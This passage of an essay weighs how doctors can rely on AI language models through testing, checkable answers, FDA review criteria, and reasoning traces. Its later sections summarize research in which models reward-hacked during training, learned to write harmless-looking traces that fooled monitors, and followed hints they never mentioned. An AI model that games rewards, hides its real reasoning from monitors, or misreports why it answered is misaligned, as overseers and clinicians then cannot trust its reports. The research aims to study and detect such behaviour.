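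In the second case, a doctor types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to get ideas for a diagnosis. McCradden and Stedman note that ChatGPT isn't an approved medical device and that its developer, OpenAI, warns against using it for medical advice, so the doctor takes on the liability. They advise her to ask what a doctor in her position would reasonably do without ChatGPT, and what other evidence supports the decision. This follows the legal standard for malpractice, which compares a doctor with similar doctors in the same circumstances.

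The second case supports doing without explanations, but it offers little support for testing, because nobody in it has validated ChatGPT for the task and the decision rests entirely on the doctor's own reasoning. The advice also works best when the model proposes something she might have thought of herself. If the model suggests a rare disease she has never seen, she will have to investigate before she can call the diagnosis reasonable.

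### How a tested model can fail elsewhere

A test shows how a model performs on cases like those in the test. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

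The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A separate network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher-risk would have scored well. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. If you draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the program ranks them correctly in 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of draws. In another 25%, both come from the same place, so the program ranks them at random and gets half of them right. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

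They then built training sets in which they controlled the rate of pneumonia. When the two sources had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When one source had about ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on the home data rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the exact size of the drop from the home data to Indiana is uncertain. Networks trained on a single source did not do significantly worse in Indiana.

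This result is a reason to test a model outside the place where its developers built it, too. A hospital can protect itself by testing the model on its own patients before relying on it.

That precaution is harder to take with a language model. A lithium tablet will contain the same substance next year, and its label lists its uses. But a developer can replace a language model with a new version, and the hospital can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Young and Matthews's pain cases showed how much the advice can depend on the model and its settings. Users can also ask about anything, including problems no tester thought of.

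Cinà and colleagues find the comparison with drugs misleading for another reason. They think complex AI is more like an X-ray machine than a drug. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand the device well enough to control the ways it can fail. Cinà and colleagues add that doctors' acceptance of unexplained drugs doesn't make ignorance desirable.

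### How many cases a test needs

Rare failures are expensive to rule out. Suppose a model causes a serious error in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

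The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without an error. If they find one error, they need about 47,000 cases in total.

The 30,000 cases cover one use of one version of the model. A hospital that uses a model for ten different jobs and updates it twice a year would need 600,000 cases annually to have the same assurance for each job. Someone also has to judge whether each answer was right. At five minutes per case, 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours.

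Real cases aren't fully independent, which makes the problem worse. If a model always mishandles a disease that affects one patient in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three people with that disease on average, and may contain none. The overall error rate would look excellent even though the model fails every patient with the disease. Testers can collect more such cases, but only for diseases they already suspect the model mishandles.

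Not every use needs such a strict limit. If a doctor will notice a bad draft of a routine letter before she sends it, an error rate of 1% may be tolerable, and 300 cases without an error are easy to collect.

### What trials have measured so far

Few available studies come close to these numbers. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 medical publications on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% had a randomized, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomized trials. These counts are approximate because the researchers classified the designs from database records without reading every paper.

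Of the 58 randomized trials whose title or abstract named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. Half didn't give enough detail to identify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the lag on the choice of model rather than on the years that trials take, which is the usual excuse. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of research, although there were only 22 of them.

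The largest trial considered here took place in 16 Kenyan clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a language model in the record system. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

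Clinicians with the model did write better notes, and experts more often rated their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits at the same group of clinics had linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors. Better decisions in the notes may have little effect on patients' health, or it may take a very large trial to detect the effect. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the model's most serious warnings in a sample of 1,000, so the trial's results depended on how they used the model as well as how good it was.

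Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the model. By the 3/n rule, finding no such harm among the 4,693 patients analyzed in that group means the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or somewhat higher because patients who share a clinician are not independent. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial was too small to measure rare harms, and that detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

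Other trials used outcomes that are easier to measure. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for patients on their way to a specialist. According to *Accountability for large language models in health care*, the trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, and the chatbot cut the average consultation from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes. Patients also found communication easier. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical model from Google. Cardiologists who used it made fewer errors and produced assessments that reviewers preferred. But 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant false statements, and the researchers considered it too early to use the model without supervision.

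None of these results shows that patients live longer or recover more often. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that a trial can more easily connect a model to the length of a consultation than to survival, which matters more but depends on many things besides the model.

### Narrower uses and checks after release

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and reply that hospitals should approve models only for specific uses, as regulators do with drugs. A hospital could approve one version of a model, with fixed instructions, to summarize English discharge letters for adult patients. It would block other requests where possible, repeat the tests whenever something changed, and keep checking samples of the model's output.

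Such checks can find common problems quickly. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%, and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the model also fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's notes. The reviewers judged that 99% of the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines, so a hospital that monitored only agreement with guidelines would have thought the tool was nearly perfect.

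Monitoring takes much longer to find rare harms. A clinic with 100 model-assisted visits a day needs 300 days to collect 30,000 cases, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that developers replace model families every six to nine months. The model would often be out of date before the clinic finished assessing it. A national network could pool enough visits in days, but it would still need people who can recognize a wrong answer, and some harms take months to appear.

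Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model is a replaceable part. A trial could establish that a way of working is useful, for example that a second opinion before prescribing prevents errors, and the clinic could update the model without repeating the trial. That would keep the evidence relevant for longer. The trial wouldn't show whether a new model has the same rare failures as the old one, so each replacement would still need its own safety tests.

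Narrow approval also rules out much of what attracts doctors to language models. A doctor with an unusual patient may want to ask a question that no test has covered. She can refuse to use the model, or ask anyway and look for another way to tell whether the answer is right.

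## The case for answers that users can check

If a model tells the doctor with the unusual patient that two rarely used drugs interact, she can check this in a drug reference, even if nobody can explain the model or has tested it on patients like hers. People who hold the third view think users mainly need evidence like this, which lets them check the specific answer they were given.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

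Fok and Weld (2023) use a maze to make this argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. If an AI answers only that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. The path makes the answer much easier to verify, even though it doesn't show how the AI searched the maze.

Computer scientists know many problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One example is coloring 20 points, some of them joined by lines, with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. There are about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible colorings, but checking one only requires comparing the two points joined by each line. Similarly, a formal proof can be hard to find, but a computer can check it.

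Fok and Weld examined 29 tasks from earlier studies to find out when explanations lead to complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All five tasks in which explanations let people verify the answer showed complementary performance. None of the other 24 clearly showed a benefit from explanations. This is suggestive, but there were only five such tasks, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The five tasks were mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, and none were clinical.

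Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if its answers are easy enough to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that gets only 10% right but gives answers she can check perfectly. She accepts its right answers and classifies the other images herself, so her accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

They also think that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but a reader who follows the schoolbook method can confirm that the answer is 95. Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning against acting on unfaithful explanations is therefore too broad, at least when the reader does the check. A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking. A program might rate a film review as positive and correctly highlight the praise that led to this rating, even though the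 reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

### When a check is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. Across five experiments, 731 participants worked on mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes were easy, people who got an explanation followed wrong answers as often as people who got only the answer. When the mazes were harder, explanations reduced overreliance, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also relied on wrong answers less when they earned more for being right.

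This may be why explanations had failed in many earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the calories in food from a photo, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. To check the AI's answer, people had to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up. This took about as much work as making the estimate themselves, so they had little reason to check.

A simple rule describes the choice. Check an answer if

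p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, H is the harm avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check in the same unit as H. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, a check finds 80% of the errors, and an error that gets through costs 100 minutes of extra care. Then 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, so the check is worth doing if it takes less than four minutes. If the error would do 100 times as much harm, even a check that took six hours would be worth it.

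A quick check can save more time than a thorough one. If a thorough check takes three minutes and prevents an average loss of four minutes per answer, it saves one minute overall. A half-minute look at a quotation that finds only half of the errors, and so prevents an average loss of 2.5 minutes, saves two minutes.

People have to guess these numbers, and fluent text can make them guess badly. A model's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones. If the prose leads the doctor to put p at 1% instead of 5%, the longest she will spend on a check falls from four minutes to 48 seconds, so she will skip a two-minute check that was worth doing. A list of sources can have the same effect. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that citations can make an answer look traceable when it isn't.

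She can also overestimate d. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors said they checked answers by rereading them, asking the model more questions or relying on gut feeling. These checks take little effort, but gut feeling is least likely to catch an error on a subject the doctor doesn't know well, which may be why she asked the model. Some doctors also looked at the references, and one used the search tool Perplexity because it lists its sources.

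The rule also hides a conflict of interest. The doctor spends the two minutes, but the patient suffers most of the harm if the doctor skips the check. A doctor who is running late can see a check as a waste of time even when it is well worth doing for the patient.

### Which clinical answers can be checked

A doctor can easily check a model's suggested dose by looking up the drug in a formulary, a reference list of drugs that often includes their doses, and comparing the doses. She also has to confirm that the model used the patient's correct weight and kidney function.

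Quotations from a patient's record are even easier to check. If a model reports that a letter from 2019 mentions a penicillin allergy, searching the letter will show whether it does. The search won't show that a specialist ruled out the allergy in 2023, so this check is better at catching invented facts than missing ones.

A doctor can check only parts of a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. She can confirm each symptom and look up whether each disease causes it, but this won't tell her whether the list is complete or in the right order. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem with a maze, in which the AI says which of three exits is nearest. A path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. They predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, but did not test this. In medicine, this would mean giving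 the evidence for and against every serious candidate, as Herrewijnen and colleagues propose. A scan or blood test might settle the question, but its price and risks would then be part of c.

Nobody can check a prognosis when the patient most needs it. If a model estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of dying within a year and he survives, the estimate may still have been right. His doctor can check the facts that went into it and find out whether about 20% of earlier patients with the same estimate died within a year. But comparing estimates with outcomes is validation, so for a prognosis the third view depends on the second.

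Fok and Weld themselves think that for most tasks, no explanation makes an answer easy to verify. They count medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations don't. Checkable answers are a good solution for doses and quotations, but at best a partial one for much of the judgment that doctors want help with.

### Do the cited sources support the answer?

A citation helps users check an answer only if the source exists, and models still invent some sources. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except the medical tool OpenEvidence returned invented citations. But Claude also found 21 real, relevant papers that neither the other chat tools nor PubMed, the standard medical database, found. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's citations on orthopedic guidelines with PubMed's records and found that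 49.34% were fully correct. Small typing errors counted as mistakes, so some of the other citations may still have led to the right paper. Even a correct citation, though, could point to a paper that didn't support the claim.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well the sources that models cite support their answers. They gave seven models 800 medical questions and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its individual statements lacked support.

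A link to a long guideline also leaves the doctor to find the right sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to put an exact quotation after every claim, so that a reader could check the claim without opening another document. The models answered 222 artificial questions using passages from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the source, and another language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all their claims.

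| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support after a new search for quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most of these models quoted accurately but often quoted too little. Almost all of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least partial support. A model might write that a patient should start a drug at a low dose and have a blood test in two weeks, then quote only a sentence about the dose. The advice about the blood test may be correct, but the doctor has to look for the evidence herself. The missing evidence was often in the passages the model had already received (last column), so developers may be able to fix much of this problem.

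Even in the best result, the quotations fully supported only 78.3% of claims. If claims are independent, an answer with three claims has a 48% chance of being fully supported. The questions also came from the guidelines, so answers to real questions may be harder to support.

### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, a similar idea helps decide which software the government regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the four conditions in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must

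- not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines
- support a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment
- let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

To meet the last condition, Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, general method and data in plain language, along with the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing ones. The FDA thinks it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's test results to the criteria in a guideline. None of these recommendations is binding, and developers can meet the condition in other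 ways.

For a language model, "basis" could mean the medical evidence for a recommendation, such as a guideline passage and a kidney test, which the model can quote and the doctor can check. It could also mean whatever led the model to the recommendation, which nobody can fully show. The FDA's examples of sources, such as guidelines and published studies, fit the first meaning better, but its request to show the logic is closer to the second. At a March 2026 public meeting recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a language model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables independent review. He didn't say how much support for the software's claims would be sufficient.

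Reviewing the basis for an answer is also easier than verifying the answer. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for certain software that estimates a patient's risk of dying in the year after a lung transplant. If the software estimates 15%, a doctor can review the patient's details and the published evidence behind the estimate, but she can't confirm that 15% is right for that patient.

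The January 2026 revision didn't change the four conditions, which are set by law, but it changed how the FDA interprets them. Software that makes a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA now also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. It moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this move doesn't change the FDA's approach to such decisions, and it's still unclear which decisions count as urgent.

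Software that advises patients remains a device, even if it cites a source for every sentence. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, a category that includes language models. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA acknowledged that some users may not recognize wrong outputs. The agency also raised the possibility of evaluating these devices in a way that resembles how doctors get their credentials, which would put more weight on testing. The discussion paper creates no new requirements. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November.

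### What if nobody has time to check?

The main objection to the third view is that busy people won't check the answers. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and gets three claims from a model about each would need two hours a day to check them all, at two minutes per claim. If checking takes more time than the model saves, she would do better to work without the model, but she will more likely keep using it and stop checking.

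People who favor checkable answers can reply that developers should make checks faster. If the right quotation appears beside each claim and the doctor can compare them in 15 seconds, the two hours become 15 minutes. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation is exact, so she doesn't need to trust a second model for that step. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explores using software to check an answer claim by claim against retrieved documents. That would save more time, but the doctor would also need a reason to trust the software's judgment.

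She doesn't have to check everything. By the rule, she should check a warfarin dose before she checks a suggestion to drink more water, because H is much larger for the dose. This works if she can tell which claims are dangerous, and better interfaces might help by drawing attention to them. Patients who use a model on their own will often find this harder.

The reply fails when a decision is urgent, and the FDA accepts this part of the objection. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet Criterion 4, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. If software warns of sepsis or stroke, the FDA therefore regulates it as a device. During a cardiac arrest, a doctor can't stop to compare a model's advice with a guideline, so any good evidence for following the advice has to come from earlier tests.

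## Do the reasons a model writes match what drove its answer?

A doctor with no time to open a guideline may still read the few lines of reasoning that come with a model's answer. If those lines show how the model arrived at a dose, she can check whether it used the right weight and kidney test. She can't check this from the reasoning if the model would have suggested the same dose whatever it wrote. *Critique of impure reason* treats a medical model's reasoning behavior as equivalent to explainable AI, and other medical research makes the same assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways, though some of the tests have problems.

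### Why the written working might be real

A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results when a calculation is too long for one pass through them. Suppose it works out a chemotherapy dose by estimating the patient's body surface area, multiplying by the standard dose and reducing the result for poor kidney function. If it can't do all of this in one pass, it uses the surface area it wrote in its reasoning to calculate the dose.

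Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, present this argument fairly, although they oppose treating traces as sufficient explanations. They cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which traces showed that models in training were cheating by earning rewards without doing what their developers wanted. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, cite a 2025 proposal to monitor traces for safety by Korbak and colleagues, who call traces "a new and fragile opportunity" in their title.

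Reasoning traces are fragile partly because training can make them misleading. When Baker and colleagues based part of the reward on a monitor's rating of the trace, models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to cheat.

The words in a trace may also matter less than they seem to. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed when researchers let them produce meaningless dots before answering. Models trained on corrupted traces can also do about as well as models trained on correct traces. Some of the benefit of a trace may therefore come from the extra computation each token allows.

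Traces also don't have to be as reliable for safety monitoring as for medical decisions. Monitoring is useful if cheating shows up in the trace reasonably often, but a doctor who relies on a trace to decide about one patient needs that trace to include the main reasons for the model's answer.

### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a reasoning trace to count as a faithful explanation. Suppose a model writes that warfarin slows clotting, that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and that a man on warfarin should therefore avoid ibuprofen.

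- Causal relevance: each step must matter. If someone changes the second step to "ibuprofen can't make the stomach bleed" and the model still gives the same answer, that step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer must come from the reasoning. It doesn't if the user wrote "I assume it's ibuprofen" and the model adopted that answer, then produced reasons for it.
- Completeness: the trace must include every important cause. If the man's age also tipped the answer, the trace has to mention his age.
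- Soundness: the steps must follow the right standards, such as logic.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't fit well with the others, because an accurate account of a model's mistake is faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Their completeness condition requires a trace to include only the factors that made a real difference, not every internal operation.

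To find out how often papers assume that traces are faithful, researchers collected 1,000 recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought. GPT-4o sorted the papers by how much they relied on traces as explanations, and people checked the results for high-stakes fields. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. In medicine, the share was 14 of 35, or 40%. For example, a system might read a chest CT scan, estimate the chance of lung cancer and write a rationale, which its developers would present as making the diagnosis transparent. If the rationale were unfaithful, the system could still be accurate, but a doctor couldn't use the rationale to find out why a diagnosis was wrong.

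### Hints that models follow but don't mention

The simplest test of a trace is to influence the answer deliberately and check whether the trace includes that influence. Turpin and colleagues did this in a 2023 study that Barez and colleagues summarize. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers, but these never included the pattern.

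In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to write long reasoning traces, giving them a hint by putting an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another 2025 test, Chua and Evans found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Training on reasoning seems to help, but DeepSeek-R1's rate differed by 20 points between the two tests, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on the test.

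Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied both methods to medicine, giving three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The position trick no longer worked, as the models wrongly chose B for only 1% or 2% of the questions after three examples with the answer at B. But a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" had a large effect when B was wrong. The table gives percentages of the 100 questions.

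| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

Claude's openness did not protect it. It followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

The test was harsh in some ways. The prompt did not warn that the hint might be wrong, and a student told by an examiner that the answer was B would probably write B too. Software looked for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgments. The prompt also asked for two to four sentences of reasoning as part of the answer, rather than the long traces that such models can produce before they answer. Still, readers of ChatGPT-5's explanations would have seen medical reasons for a diagnosis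 that the model usually rejected when nobody suggested it.

Doctors often give hints like this. A doctor who types "I think this is gout, what do you recommend?" has already suggested an answer in the prompt.

According to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find good evidence for it, in which case the evidence in the trace contributed to the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad also note that researchers disagree about what an unmentioned hint means. Zaman and Srivastava's caution is a good reason not to read 25% as the share of faithful traces. It applies less to Afolabi and colleagues' wrong hints, because the hint, rather than the evidence in the case, explains why the answer changed. Hint tests can also understate unfaithfulness, because a model that always mentioned hints might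 still write other steps that had no effect on its answer.

### The trace and the answer can differ

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared a model's trace with the answer that users see. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version the sentence gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option, and in another it only stated that the option was correct.

The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4, a commercial model released in March 2026, chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the false evidence and 49% after the assertion. For gpt-oss-120b, a large model whose full traces users can read, the figures were 43% and 62%. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 did worst, at 63% and 73%. An assertion attributed to an authority moved GPT-5.4 towards the suggested answer by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 for one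 attributed to the patient.

On a subset of 1,153 questions, the two models with open traces mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of traces. Visible answers mentioned it much less often. GPT-5.4 mentioned the false evidence in 48% of its answers and the assertion in 13%, and gpt-oss-120b mentioned them in 46% and 7%. These rates include cases in which the model mentioned the sentence but rejected it, so they don't measure how often a misled model reported the cause of its answer. They do show that a trace can contain important information that the answer leaves out.

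The same study tested whether a trace can carry an influence that it never mentions. Linzmayer and Elhadad chose 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model had adopted the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, added each partial trace to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model complete it 30 times. Any remaining influence towards the wrong option therefore had to come from the partial trace. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the misleading sentence had given false evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion.

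The words in these traces led the model to the wrong answer. But the traces failed the completeness condition, because a reader would have seen the argument without learning what prompted it. The result comes from selected traces by one small model, without a comparison to ordinary traces, in which a model may also settle on its answer late.

A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 46% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers by reading its traces, while falsely flagging 5% of normal ones. It caught 78% when given a description of what misled reasoning looks like, but that figure is probably optimistic because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data. The best result from reading only the visible answers was 32%.

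### Taking the reasons away

Researchers can also remove a reason and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with reasoning traces in 2023. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to support its answer with up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Blanking out a quotation changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the stated reasons came after the decision.

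Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed after 23.3% of these removals. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

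Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with each other and found that pairs gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. If two models each cite five concepts and have one in common, they share one of nine distinct concepts, or 11%, so the typical pair had less than one in common. They conclude that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is well founded.

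### What removal tests can miss

Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack, and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and that any one of these would be enough for a model to diagnose a heart attack. Removing any one finding leaves the other two, so the diagnosis doesn't change. The removal test would therefore score all three findings as unnecessary, even though the model based its answer entirely on them.

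SHAP would give a different result because it averages each finding's effect over every order in which the findings can be added. If the model puts the chance of a heart attack at 10% with none of the three findings and 90% with one or more, the first finding added always raises the chance by 80 percentage points and the others add nothing. Each finding comes first in a third of the orders, so SHAP gives each about 27 points, while the removal test gives each zero. Researchers could get closer to the SHAP result by removing findings in combination, but that takes many more runs.

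In Afolabi and colleagues' own example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and large bubbles containing microbes in his white blood cells. These signs point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. An unchanged answer would therefore show only that the model could still read the rest of the question.

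This may also explain why correct answers scored lower. A question is often easy because several findings point to the same diagnosis, so removing one doesn't change the answer. In a hard question, one detail may decide between two diagnoses. In Bolla and colleagues' data, removing a concept changed the answer of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, for 3.5% of concepts on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, though there were only 23 hard questions. Redundant evidence would produce this pattern, but so would shortcuts, and the test can't distinguish between them.

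Chance can push the score in the other direction. GPT-4o mini gave its usual answer in 92% of repeated runs of an unchanged question, so two runs would disagree at least 8% of the time. Its answers changed after 25% of the removals. For OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, two runs would disagree at least 27% of the time, and answers changed after 28% of the removals. If both parts of the experiment used the same random settings, nearly all of that model's "necessary" concepts could be noise. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, two of the three necessary concepts are DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. These are conclusions a reader would draw from the case, not findings in it, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed.

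The low overlap between models can also be explained more simply by variation within each model. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts shared only about 3% to 14% of their items from one run to the next. Lists from two different models therefore overlapped about as much as lists from two runs of the same model. Some of the difference may be wording, such as "heart defect" in one list and "cardiac anomaly" in another.

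Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that deleting steps helped the models more often than it harmed them is also doubtful. For ChatGPT-5, deletions corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of right ones. But the model started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so deletions spoiled the equivalent of 4.6 answers and corrected 2.5, lowering average accuracy from 92% to 90%.

None of these studies ran the same test on doctors. If a cardiologist listed her reasons for diagnosing a heart attack, removing one of them would rarely change her diagnosis either. Barez and colleagues still think it's fair to hold models to a high standard, partly because developers can train a model, on purpose or by accident, to leave things out of its trace. That is a reason to check traces more carefully, but we can't infer from it what score a faithful trace would get.

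### Changing the facts

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoided part of this problem by changing facts and checking the trace as well as the answer. In one example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness, an illness that can follow a fast climb. The model named the condition in its trace and correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that affects people who live at high altitude for years. The model wrote a new trace about "acute mountain sickness" and chose acetazolamide again.

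The answer may still be the best of the four, since doctors have tried acetazolamide for the chronic illness too. But the trace is wrong, because it describes a condition the question no longer mentions. A doctor would have to compare the trace closely with her question to catch the error.

Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. For the 11 whose traces they could analyze, they made 10,615 changes to a patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition, or whether a symptom was present.

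| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

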